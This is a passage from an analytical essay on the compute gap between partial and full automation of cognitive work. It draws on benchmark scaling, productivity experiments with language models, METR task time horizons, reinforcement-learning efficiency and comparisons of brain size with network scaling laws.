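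These comparisons rely on people's sense of how much better one model is than another, which may be poor. Ho and colleagues point out that many users found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although it was more than 50% larger on this scale. One explanation they offer is that OpenAI released several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the improvement gradually. Another is that scores for the oldest models are sparse, so the estimate for GPT-3 could be off, in which case users may have been right about which step was bigger. If the estimate is sound, users misjudged the two steps, and Davidson could have made the same kind of mistake when he guessed how many more steps were needed.

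The conversion into OOMs is also less certain than the table suggests. When Ho and colleagues ignored recipes and fitted a line through all models with known training compute, they got a higher value of about 0.51 units per OOM, which would shrink the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-5 to 3.2 OOMs. That value is probably too high, because models with more compute also tended to have better algorithms, and the slope of the line includes the effect of both. Training compute can also be a poor guide to ability at the frontier. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did slightly better on this scale, with about a fifth of the training compute.

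Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, complicate matters further. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Epoch AI's regularly updated version of the scale, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, at a medium setting, at 150. Judging by where these models stand on the original scale, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth roughly 10 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

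At 10 points per OOM, the faster rate is equivalent to 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year and the slower one to 0.6. Counting the whole 1.4 is legitimate because effective compute includes every improvement in method by definition. But the figure of 10 points per OOM comes from Llama models that differed in scale and did no reasoning of this kind. If reasoning helps with mathematics and coding much more than with other cognitive work, the index will overstate how far AI has moved across Moravec's landscape.

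### How far apart are easy and hard tests?

Applying the same exchange rate to benchmarks gives another measure of differences in difficulty. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes them. At 1.4 OOMs a year, saturating a single benchmark takes between 1.4 and 4.2 OOMs of effective compute. So the problems researchers collect in one field at one time can take almost as much compute to get through as Davidson's whole gap. The figures don't translate directly, because a new benchmark may start with scores near zero or well above 20%, but they make a very small gap less likely.

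Tests within one subject can also differ greatly. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini solved 78% of a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition but only 19% of FrontierMath, a much more advanced set.

The number of OOMs between an easy benchmark and a hard one depends heavily on what score counts as solving a benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the hardest benchmarks in their collection were still well beyond the best models of 2025, so scoring 50% on them would take a capability above GPT-5's 2.65. Scoring 50% on WinoGrande, at the easy end of the collection, takes a capability of 0, which would put it more than 6.8 OOMs below the hardest benchmarks. But each WinoGrande question has only two possible answers, so a model could get 50% by guessing. Scoring 90% takes a capability of 2.2, which is only 1.2 OOMs below 2.65.

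One could cite the 6.8 as evidence of a wide gap or the 1.2 as evidence of a narrow one. Each figure is a minimum for its own standard, because the hardest benchmarks lie somewhere above 2.65. Ho and colleagues also warn that their method probably exaggerates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, the data come from the flat part of the S-curve and give little indication of where it will start to rise. The far end of Finnveden's curves has the same problem.

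The slope, α, is the quantity in the formula that most resembles the effective FLOP gap. A steep slope means that a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to solving most of them with little extra compute. If all cognitive work were one benchmark, scored by the share of tasks AI can do, going from 20% to 90% would take a rise in capability of 3.6 ÷ α. That is about 9 OOMs with a slope of 1, like WinoGrande's, and 4 OOMs with a slope of 2.3. At the steeper slope, going from 90% to 99% would take another 2.7 OOMs. An S-curve never quite reaches 100%, so the problem of how to count the hardest tasks arises here too. No one has measured the slope for the economy, and a benchmark's slope is no substitute, because benchmarks cover narrow, carefully chosen sets of problems.

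The common scale supports one assumption behind the gap, that a single number can describe how capable a model is. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for about 71% of the variation in results on average. However, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse pattern. The order in which AI learns to do tasks therefore depends partly on what developers choose to work on. Results may also be more closely correlated across benchmarks than across real tasks. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are often unrealistic and cover only part of economically useful work.

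### Compute and output at work

Two experiments tried to measure directly how a model's training compute affects the productivity of people doing paid work. The earlier one, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), gave 300 professional translators a total of 1,800 tasks, with help from one of 13 language models or none. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

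For the later experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again assigned each person one of 13 models or no AI. The tasks took about 25 minutes and included revising a financial report, analysing the results of a trial and making presentation slides. Experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale, and a good grade doubled the participant's pay.

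Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81%, but a better model added much less. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a cut of about 6%, but this estimate is so imprecise (p ≈ 0.31) that the true effect could be zero. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to algorithms, but that split depends on the same imprecise estimate. The split also comes from comparing models by compute alone, although the larger models were often newer and had better algorithms too.

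If these effects compounded, 4 OOMs would make translators about 59% faster and cut the other professionals' time by about 22%. Moving from 20% to 100% automation would be a far larger change, since no human time would be needed afterward. But this difference may not mean that the gap is enormous, because the experiments measured how much AI helps a person who stays in charge of the task, and that person may limit the gain.

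Merali had AI models work alone on tasks that needed only analysis and writing. Their average grade rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people working without AI. When people worked with the models, the final grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used, because people improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse.

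The models' own grades are more relevant to the effective FLOP gap, since its definition is about what AI can do by itself. At 0.51 points per OOM, going from the human average of 3.52 to a grade of 6 takes almost 5 OOMs of physical compute, and more in effective compute, because the newer models also had better algorithms. This is far slower than AI's progress through the human range in Go. Like the Go result, however, it covers improvement on only one kind of task.

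The experiment also included tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical and written tasks but by only $0.34 on these multi-step tasks, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A difference this large within three office occupations would normally suggest a wide compute gap between partial and full automation, but some of it may come from missing software connections. Participants had only a chat window, and the models could not use the tools the tasks required. An employer could supply those connections without training a larger model.

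## Do longer tasks need far more training compute?

Long tasks may be harder to train for, which could be another reason, besides missing software connections, that AI helped so little with Merali's multi-step tasks. A model learning to finish sentences can check each guess against the next word, but one learning to run an advertising campaign may have to wait months for the results. If training compute rises in proportion to the wait, the longest tasks in the economy could take millions of times as much compute to train for as the shortest.

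### One data point a year

Cotra's formula for training compute includes the wait as H, the effective horizon length. More precisely, H is the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Training is a long series of such changes. The model keeps computing while it acts, so a data point that takes a year of activity costs as much as 30 million data points that take a second each. With everything else equal, training compute rises by the same factor, which is 7.5 OOMs. (The year is subjective. With enough chips a developer could run through it in hours, but the number of FLOP would be the same.)

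In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses this to estimate the gap. If models with a horizon of one second can do the first 20% of cognitive work, and AGI needs a horizon of one year and a model at least as large, the gap is more than 7.5 OOMs. He thought the real horizons would be closer together, so he chose ten seconds and one month. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, which he rounds to 5 OOMs.

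The low end of that range is easy to defend. Cotra thought that models with short horizons could take over or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. One of her examples is customer service, where a call lasts a few minutes and the right answer usually depends on what the customer has just said. Routine coding, booking appointments and copy-editing also divide into short pieces that someone can judge quickly.

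She argued for long horizons because an AI that could replace people in any job would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as they do, and ordinary training methods are nowhere near that efficient. She expected that developers would have to train a model to be a good learner, and they can only tell which of two models learns better by watching both learn something. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years. Even training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain to learn new video games as fast as people do would take about 2e25 FLOP, she estimated, assuming a horizon of one hour. With a horizon of one second, the same formula gives about 6e21.

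Davidson nevertheless gave the argument a weight of only 2 out of 5. Researchers disagree about whether effective horizon length is a useful concept, and he didn't know whether the AI that reaches 20% would have a different horizon from AGI. The second doubt matters more, because if the horizon is the same for both, it raises both compute requirements equally and leaves the gap unchanged. He would give the argument more weight if AGI turned out to need a very large amount of compute. Long horizons would be a likely reason for that, while short ones would still be enough for much valuable work. The argument also overlaps with his comparison of AlphaStar and GPT-1. He thought AlphaStar's longer horizon probably partly explained why it took so much more compute, so adding the two results would count some of the same difference twice.

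### Can a model learn long tasks from short ones?

The 7.5 OOM estimate is based on the assumption that a model learns a year-long task only from year-long attempts. People don't learn that way, and Cotra lists several reasons why models might not have to either. A model can imitate experts step by step. Human overseers can reward behaviour they expect to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A long decision may also consist of many short reasoning steps that a model can learn separately. And some skills carry over to longer problems without further training. For example, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has practised on.

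As a small example, Cotra says that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota became very strong with an effective horizon of about 2 minutes, although a typical game takes about 20. The program was mediocre at strategy for the whole game but made up for that with excellent short-term tactics.

Most training would probably mix short and long horizons, and the compute needed would depend on the mixture. If 1% of the data must have a horizon of one year and the rest can have a horizon of one second, the average is about 3e5 seconds (three and a half days), which is still 5.5 OOMs more than one second. Cotra also considers a mixture of timescales from one second to about 32 years, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes (3 OOMs more than one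 second) if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years (about 8 OOMs more than one second) if it is 20%.

Nobody has measured that share. Some of the people Cotra spoke to thought that even these mixtures were too pessimistic. They thought nearly all of the compute goes into learning to predict text and other data, which gives feedback at every step, and that a model that has learned to do this well would need only a little extra training to reach human level at most long tasks. Horizon length would then add almost nothing to the gap. Cotra was very uncertain which view was right.

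### One bit per attempt

Between 2018 and 2023, developers trained language models mostly by having them predict text. They have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares how much a model can learn from each method.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a model predicts the next token and then sees the right answer, it can gain at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits for most of training, once it predicts well. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded, and that result gives it at most one bit. Ord assumes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt for the reasoning problems developers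 used around 2024, and guesses a million for a software task that takes a person an hour and a half. Reinforcement learning therefore provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same amount of compute.

A fixed handicap of this kind would not widen the gap, because it would raise the compute needed for easy and hard tasks by the same factor. But the handicap grows with the length of the attempt, so it is Cotra's H measured in tokens. If tokens rise in proportion to the time a person would need, a task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours gives one bit for every 1.3 billion tokens. The model would learn about 1,300 times less per token than from the hour-and-a-half task, a difference of 3 OOMs.

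Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less than the limit from text. He also notes that a reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from the internet is nearly useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas it always helps to know whether one has completed the task. Cotra suggests that there may also be less to learn, because the small size of the human genome may be a hint that the part of intelligence that takes years to test is fairly small too. If long tasks require only a few bits beyond what a model already knows, developers could feasibly use a lot of compute to learn each one.

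Reinforcement learning has worked very well in mathematics and programming. Ord's explanation is that it teaches narrow skills in depth but adds little breadth. DeepMind's Go program was far better than any person at Go but couldn't play even tic-tac-toe. Training by prediction improved models in thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, but he expects reinforcement learning to help mainly with the subjects that developers select. If he is right, developers would have to run long training separately in many fields, and progress in programming would make the gap for all cognitive work look smaller than it is.

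Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from results for OpenAI's reasoning models that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the performance gain from 100 times as much runtime compute. Developers could make such large increases at first because they had started with very little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's estimate is based on little data.

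### How long a task can AI complete?

Effective horizon length describes how a model is trained, and testing the finished model cannot reveal it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests how long a task a finished model can do and expresses the result as a "time horizon". Despite their similar names, the two measures can be very different for the same model. GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting one token at a time, which gives it an effective horizon of about a second or less, but METR puts its time horizon at 3.5 minutes.

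To find a model's time horizon, METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long they take. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(b × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is the steepness of the curve and σ is the same function as in the benchmark formula. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. h is measured in the time a person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

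METR's January 2026 update puts the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. This is 61 times the horizon of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, or nearly six doublings. METR's regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. The horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four months.

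Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap is wider when the curve is shallower. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, for example, the 80% horizon must double 2.3 times to reach the current 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, that takes about nine months.

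The figure for Mythos is a lower bound because METR has too few long tasks. The January update increased the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those take a person eight hours or more, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are few tasks near a model's limit. In March 2026, METR described a correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figure for GPT-5 may be somewhat too high.

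A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was within this easier range.

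The rise in time horizons is good evidence against the simplest version of the horizon-length argument. GPT-4 could do tasks hundreds of times longer than the interval at which it got feedback in training, so some skills carry over to longer tasks. The rise is weaker evidence about tasks that take hours, because developers had added reinforcement learning on long problems by the time models could do them. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon grew by a factor of at least 270, or 2.4 OOMs. Effective compute probably grew by more than that in the same three years, so the compute needed for training could have risen in proportion to task length.

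### From task length to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the relationship between time horizon and compute directly. They argue that if both have grown at constant rates, the horizon must follow a power law:

time horizon ∝ (effective training compute)^γ

They estimate γ as Ho and colleagues did in their study of benchmarks, by comparing models of different sizes with the same training recipe, here from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Most of the models' horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. The best fit is γ ≈ 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes 2^(1/0.454), or about 4.6, times as much effective compute (0.66 OOMs). A tenfold longer horizon takes 2.2 OOMs.

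This is more compute than the horizon argument implies, since in Cotra's formula a task ten times as long needs only ten times as much training compute for a model of the same size. The two figures measure different things. The larger Llama and Qwen models had no special training on long tasks. They did better on them because they were more capable in general, and improving general capability seems to be a compute-intensive way to reach longer tasks.

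Suppose AI starts with a horizon of 16 hours and has to reach 2,000 hours, a full working year. This is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings, which take 28 months at four months each. Multiplying that time by the yearly growth in effective compute, about 1.4 OOMs judging by Epoch AI's capability index, gives 3.3 OOMs. Multiplying the number of doublings by Whitfill and colleagues' 0.66 OOMs per doubling instead gives 4.6 OOMs.

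| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Years at four months each | OOMs, from elapsed time | OOMs, from Whitfill and colleagues' power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 11.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The last two columns differ because, under the power law, a horizon that doubles every four months would require effective compute to grow by 2 OOMs a year, not 1.4. Perhaps effective compute has been growing faster than the index indicates. Or reinforcement learning on long tasks may have extended the leading models' horizons with less extra compute than scale alone required for Llama and Qwen, which would make the lower figures more plausible.

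Either column gives the size of the gap only if AI with the starting horizon can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI with a 2,000-hour horizon can perform all of them. The first condition is a guess, and starting at one hour instead of 40 nearly doubles the result. The second is doubtful because METR's tasks cover so little of the economy. METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive images poorly. If the same power law held there, catching up would take 3.5 to 4.4 OOMs, about as much as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap, though better training on images might achieve it with far less compute.

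### What could break the conversion?

Any finite time horizon may be the wrong endpoint. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR point out that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, in the sense that it could do tasks of any length that people can. No number of doublings leads from 16 hours to infinity, so at some point the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially, and the last few doublings would need hardly any compute. This could happen because a system that can do a month's work already has every skill that a year's work requires.

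A fixed 50% or 80% reliability standard ignores the fact that people also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task that AI can complete as reliably as a person. This horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's, and the post argues that it may be growing faster than exponentially. By this measure, fewer than seven doublings would remain.

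Other evidence suggests that the table's figures are too low. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the line relating horizon to compute flattens slightly at the top, so each doubling of the horizon may take a larger increase in compute than the last. They treat this as weak evidence, since part of the flattening disappears once they correct for how Meta balanced model size against the amount of training text. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company had projected, with a slowdown from about 2028, they forecast that a 50% horizon of one week will arrive about two years later than on the old trend, or seven years later with the flattening included.

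Converting elapsed time to compute also has problems. Some of the recent growth in horizons came from letting models use more runtime compute, which doesn't add to training compute. The growth rate of effective compute may also be changing as AI takes over part of AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a November 2026 METR study, which found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. If effective compute grew 1.9 times as fast while the horizon still doubled every four months, the 3.3 OOMs in the table would become 6.2. A power law avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on dates, though Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts assume that compute for experiments, rather than the supply of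 researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve.

The most serious doubt is whether horizons on test tasks apply to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI completes far shorter tasks than METR's trend predicts. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

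*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a new set of METR evaluations, which includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays some of the results. In one judgement task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is especially long, but both are hard for a computer to mark. Feedback on such work may be scarce however short the task is, in which case task length would be a poor guide to the compute needed to learn it.

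## How can a difference in brain size be read as a difference in training compute?

Tests of AI systems, whether they measure scores or task length, only cover capabilities up to those of the best existing system. Brains cover the whole range, because people can do everything full automation requires and animals with smaller brains can do much less. If a brain's size and experience correspond to a training run, the differences in size and experience between a less capable brain and a more capable one can be used to estimate the compute gap between partial and full automation.

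The *Takeoff speeds report* makes this estimate in three steps. Davidson picks two brains, one that might manage less than a fifth of cognitive tasks and one that could do nearly all of them. He treats the ratio of their sizes as a ratio of FLOP/s. Then he converts that into a ratio of training compute. In this analogy, brain size stands for model size, lifetime experience for training data, and the animal's or person's ability for the model's performance.

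### Two conversion rules

The first rule comes from the DeepMind study that introduced Chinchilla scaling, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly this much compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) that, for a fixed amount of compute (C), give the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that N and D should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, clearly outperformed Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times the parameters and only 300 billion tokens.

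If brains work the same way, one that is 10 times as large needs 10 times as much experience, and each moment of experience takes 10 times as much computation. Training compute rises 100-fold:

C₂ ÷ C₁ = (N₂ ÷ N₁)²

The second rule keeps the amount of experience fixed. A brain that runs at F FLOP/s for a learning period of T seconds performs F × T FLOP. If T is the same for both brains, only the cost per second differs, and a brain 10 times as large means 10 times as much training compute:

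C₂ ÷ C₁ = F₂ ÷ F₁

Davidson assumes F and N rise together, so the two rules differ only in the exponent. The first rule always gives a gap twice as wide as the second, measured in orders of magnitude.

The exponent of 2 comes from research on language models, and the estimate has changed before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5 times as large on twice as much data. By that rule, a model 10 times as large takes about 27 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods put the increase at between 100 and 150 times.

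Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's balance. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 10 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Compute still grows with the square of parameter count as long as developers exceed the recommendation by the same factor at every size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, reports that other groups also found that parameters and data should grow at roughly equal rates, although the best number of tokens per parameter depends on the quality of the text.

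It may seem obvious that the second rule is right whenever two brains have had equal experience. But the gap is about networks, whose developers can add data as well as parameters, and here the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss is useful:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that a perfect model would still have. The second term is the penalty for being small, and the third is the penalty for having seen too little data. A larger brain with the same experience reduces only the second term. Suppose α and β are equal, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues found, and let s be the second term's share of the two penalties. A small increase in brain size then brings the same improvement as multiplying a well-balanced network's compute by the size ratio raised to the power 2s. If small size is the brain's only limitation, s is 1 and the first rule applies even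 though experience is fixed. If the two penalties are equal, s is one half and the second rule applies. If the brain is mainly limited by lack of experience, extra size helps very little.

Whether people are short of data depends on how one counts experience. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has at least 1e14 synapses, or 100,000 per second of life. If each second counts as one data point, people have far too little data, and larger brains should hardly help them. If each bit of sensory input counts instead, people have plenty of data, because the eyes alone send the brain something like 10 million bits a second. Over 32 years that adds up to 1e16 bits, more than the synapses could store at a few bits each.

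### Do larger brains learn for longer?

The external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked why animals with larger brains should get more training data, and offered some evidence that they do. The reviewer compared the ages at which young animals reach stage 4 of object permanence, when they search for an object they have seen someone hide completely. The ages come from a 2004 book by Gómez on the development of apes, monkeys and children.

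| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Age at stage 4 | Weeks per billion neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 250 million | 2 weeks | 8 |
| Dog | 500 million | 2 weeks | 4 |
| Monkey | 500 million to 3 billion | 1 to 2 months | 6 |
| Non-human great ape | 7.5 to 9 billion | 5 months | 2.5 |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 8 months | 2 |

The reviewer sees a nearly constant two weeks of development per billion neurons, as the first rule would require. That holds fairly well for apes and humans, but cats take four times as long per neuron as humans. From cats to humans, the number of neurons rises 65-fold and development time about 17-fold, so development time grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68. If development time measures training data, a brain with 10 times as many neurons takes about 48 times the training compute, which is between the results of the two rules and closer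 to the first.

The human neuron count is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. Across that range, the power varies only from about 0.64 to 0.77. The small number of species is a bigger weakness, since five rows are too few to establish a law.

Much broader data support this. In *Longevity and sexual maturity vary across species with number of cortical neurons*, Herculano-Houzel (2019) analyzed more than 700 species of birds and mammals and found that the age of sexual maturity correlates more closely with the number of neurons in the cortex than with body mass or metabolic rate. Humans mature at about the age expected from their neuron count.

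In the reviewer's table, larger-brained animals reach the same milestone later. This doesn't fit the analogy with networks very well, because the loss formula implies that a larger network needs less data than a smaller one to perform equally well. The reviewer suggests that larger-brained animals learn on a slower schedule so that they can take in lessons from a longer period. Training schedules have a similar effect in networks. Developers gradually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a model partway through a long schedule does worse than one that has finished a short schedule on the same amount of data. An eight-month-old baby might likewise be early in a long course of training that a kitten completes quickly.

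Larger brains may also take longer to build. *2D and 3D Stem Cell Models of Primate Cortical Development* reports that macaque neurons grown in a dish matured faster than human and chimpanzee ones. Those cells had no experience to learn from, so at least part of the slower development in apes and humans is due to biological timing. This doesn't explain why children reach the milestone three months later than other apes, because human and chimpanzee neurons matured at similar rates. Time in the womb doesn't explain it either, since prenatal development lasts 35 weeks in chimpanzees and 38 in humans, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*.

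The reviewer knew of no evidence that larger brains within a species get more training. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) considers what would happen if they needed it. He applies the square rule to a person with a brain twice the usual size and concludes that growing up would take 60 years instead of 15. It would take only 30, because the larger brain needs four times the compute but also performs twice as much each second.

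*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, contained between 14.7 and 32 billion neurons in a study of 94 Danish adults. People at the top of that range don't take twice as long to grow up as people at the bottom, a difference that would be easy to notice. The reviewer therefore argues for halving, in OOMs, any estimate that applies the first rule to differences among people. The halved estimate is reasonable as a cautious minimum, but the absence of longer childhoods doesn't prove the second rule, because people might have more experience than their brains can fully use.

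### Neurons, synapses and parameters

Both rules depend on how brain size is measured. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but only 19% are in the cortex. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, where the typical neuron has very few synapses. Comparing whole-brain neuron counts may therefore give a very different ratio from comparing synapses.

Synapses aren't equivalent to parameters either. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that what a neuron computes depends on its branching shape and membrane channels as well as its number of synapses. The reviewer thought that an artificial network might match the brain with 1% as many parameters as the cortex has synapses.

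An error of this kind affects this comparison much less than it affects the estimate of 1e36 FLOP for AGI. If one parameter does the work of 100 synapses in both brains, the factor cancels when one brain is divided by the other, and the gap stays the same. The gap changes only if the two brains differ in such respects. These differences could be substantial for distant species, whose brains differ in more than the amount of tissue available for thinking. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) lists body size, lifespan and energy needs as other possible reasons why neuron counts vary.

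A difference between the scaling exponents of brains and networks would not cancel. The reviewer cites an experiment in which two language model designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, improved with compute at different rates. When a transformer gets 10 times the compute, an LSTM needs about 15 times to keep up. A gap of 4 OOMs for LSTMs would therefore be 3.4 OOMs for transformers. If brains gain more or less from size than networks do, every estimate that starts from brains will be too small or too large by a similar proportion.

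Researchers disagree about where these exponents come from. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, trace them to general features of transformers, such as the softmax function and the way many layers average out one another's errors. If they are right, we have no particular reason to expect brains to share the exponents. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a leading alternative, that the exponents mainly reflect the structure of the data. Brains and networks that learn about the same world might then improve at similar rates. But according to the same paper, the exponents can also change with how a network learns or how developers prepare the data.

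### Evolution as pretraining

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain that a newborn starts with. One could see evolution as pretraining and a lifetime as the short fine-tuning that follows. On that view, both conversion rules leave out most of the training.

However, simply adding evolution to the total would make the compute gap between two related species practically zero, however much their abilities differ. Cotra's figures are 1e41 FLOP for evolution and 1e24 for a human lifetime. Related species share nearly all of that evolutionary history, so their totals would be almost identical.

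Evolution cannot have set the strength of each synapse the way pretraining sets each parameter of a network. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, or roughly one for every 17,000 synapses, which is far too few. It can specify cell types, the overall wiring and the rules by which synapses change. Evolution is therefore more like the researchers who design a network and its training method, and their contribution belongs in the software multiplier of the effective-compute framework.

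The objection still matters in this weaker form, because species can differ in design as well as in size. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that biological intelligence depends on structure that is in place before learning starts. If a better design accounts for part of the difference between two species, attributing all of it to size overstates the effect of compute and underestimates the gap. Davidson adds an allowance for software when he compares species, but it is a guess. People share almost all of their evolutionary history, so comparisons among them mostly avoid this problem.

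### One scaling law for brains and networks?

Some writers reply that design has mattered very little, and that brains and networks follow the same scaling law. All mammal brains have the same main parts, and the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, which left little time for a major new component to evolve, so the changes were mostly in brain size and the length of childhood.

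Supporters of this view rank brains and networks by the total computation they perform while learning. Their rough estimates are 1e11 operations for a roundworm, 1e17 for a honeybee, 2e21 for a cat, 2e22 for a raven and 1e25 for a person by the age of 30. GPT-3, at 3e23, falls between the raven and the person. They argue that this order matches what each system can do. They also argue that data has grown with size in both brains and networks, as the first rule would predict.

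The ranking is some evidence that compute matters across very different systems, but it covers 14 OOMs, and almost any sensible measure would put a worm below a cat and a cat below a person. Estimating the gap requires knowing how much ability changes over 1 or 2 OOMs, and at that scale the details matter more. For example, the estimate for people includes 30 years of learning, while the one for cats includes only about eight months. It is also hard to say whether a language model is more capable than a raven, because they have hardly any tasks in common.

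Grok 4 is not AGI, yet its training compute is about 50 times even this higher estimate for a person. Supporters of the scaling law can answer that compute limits ability without guaranteeing it, and that a network may need better algorithms to make full use of its training. That defence is fair, but it means that equal compute doesn't imply equal ability.

A second comparison matches parts of the brain with networks that do similar work. If a neuron in the cortex has about a thousand synapses, the main language areas have between 400 billion and a trillion. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, so one parameter looks roughly equivalent to one synapse. The auditory cortex has a similar number of synapses, but OpenAI's Whisper uses little more than a billion parameters, several hundred times fewer, to transcribe speech nearly as well as people do.

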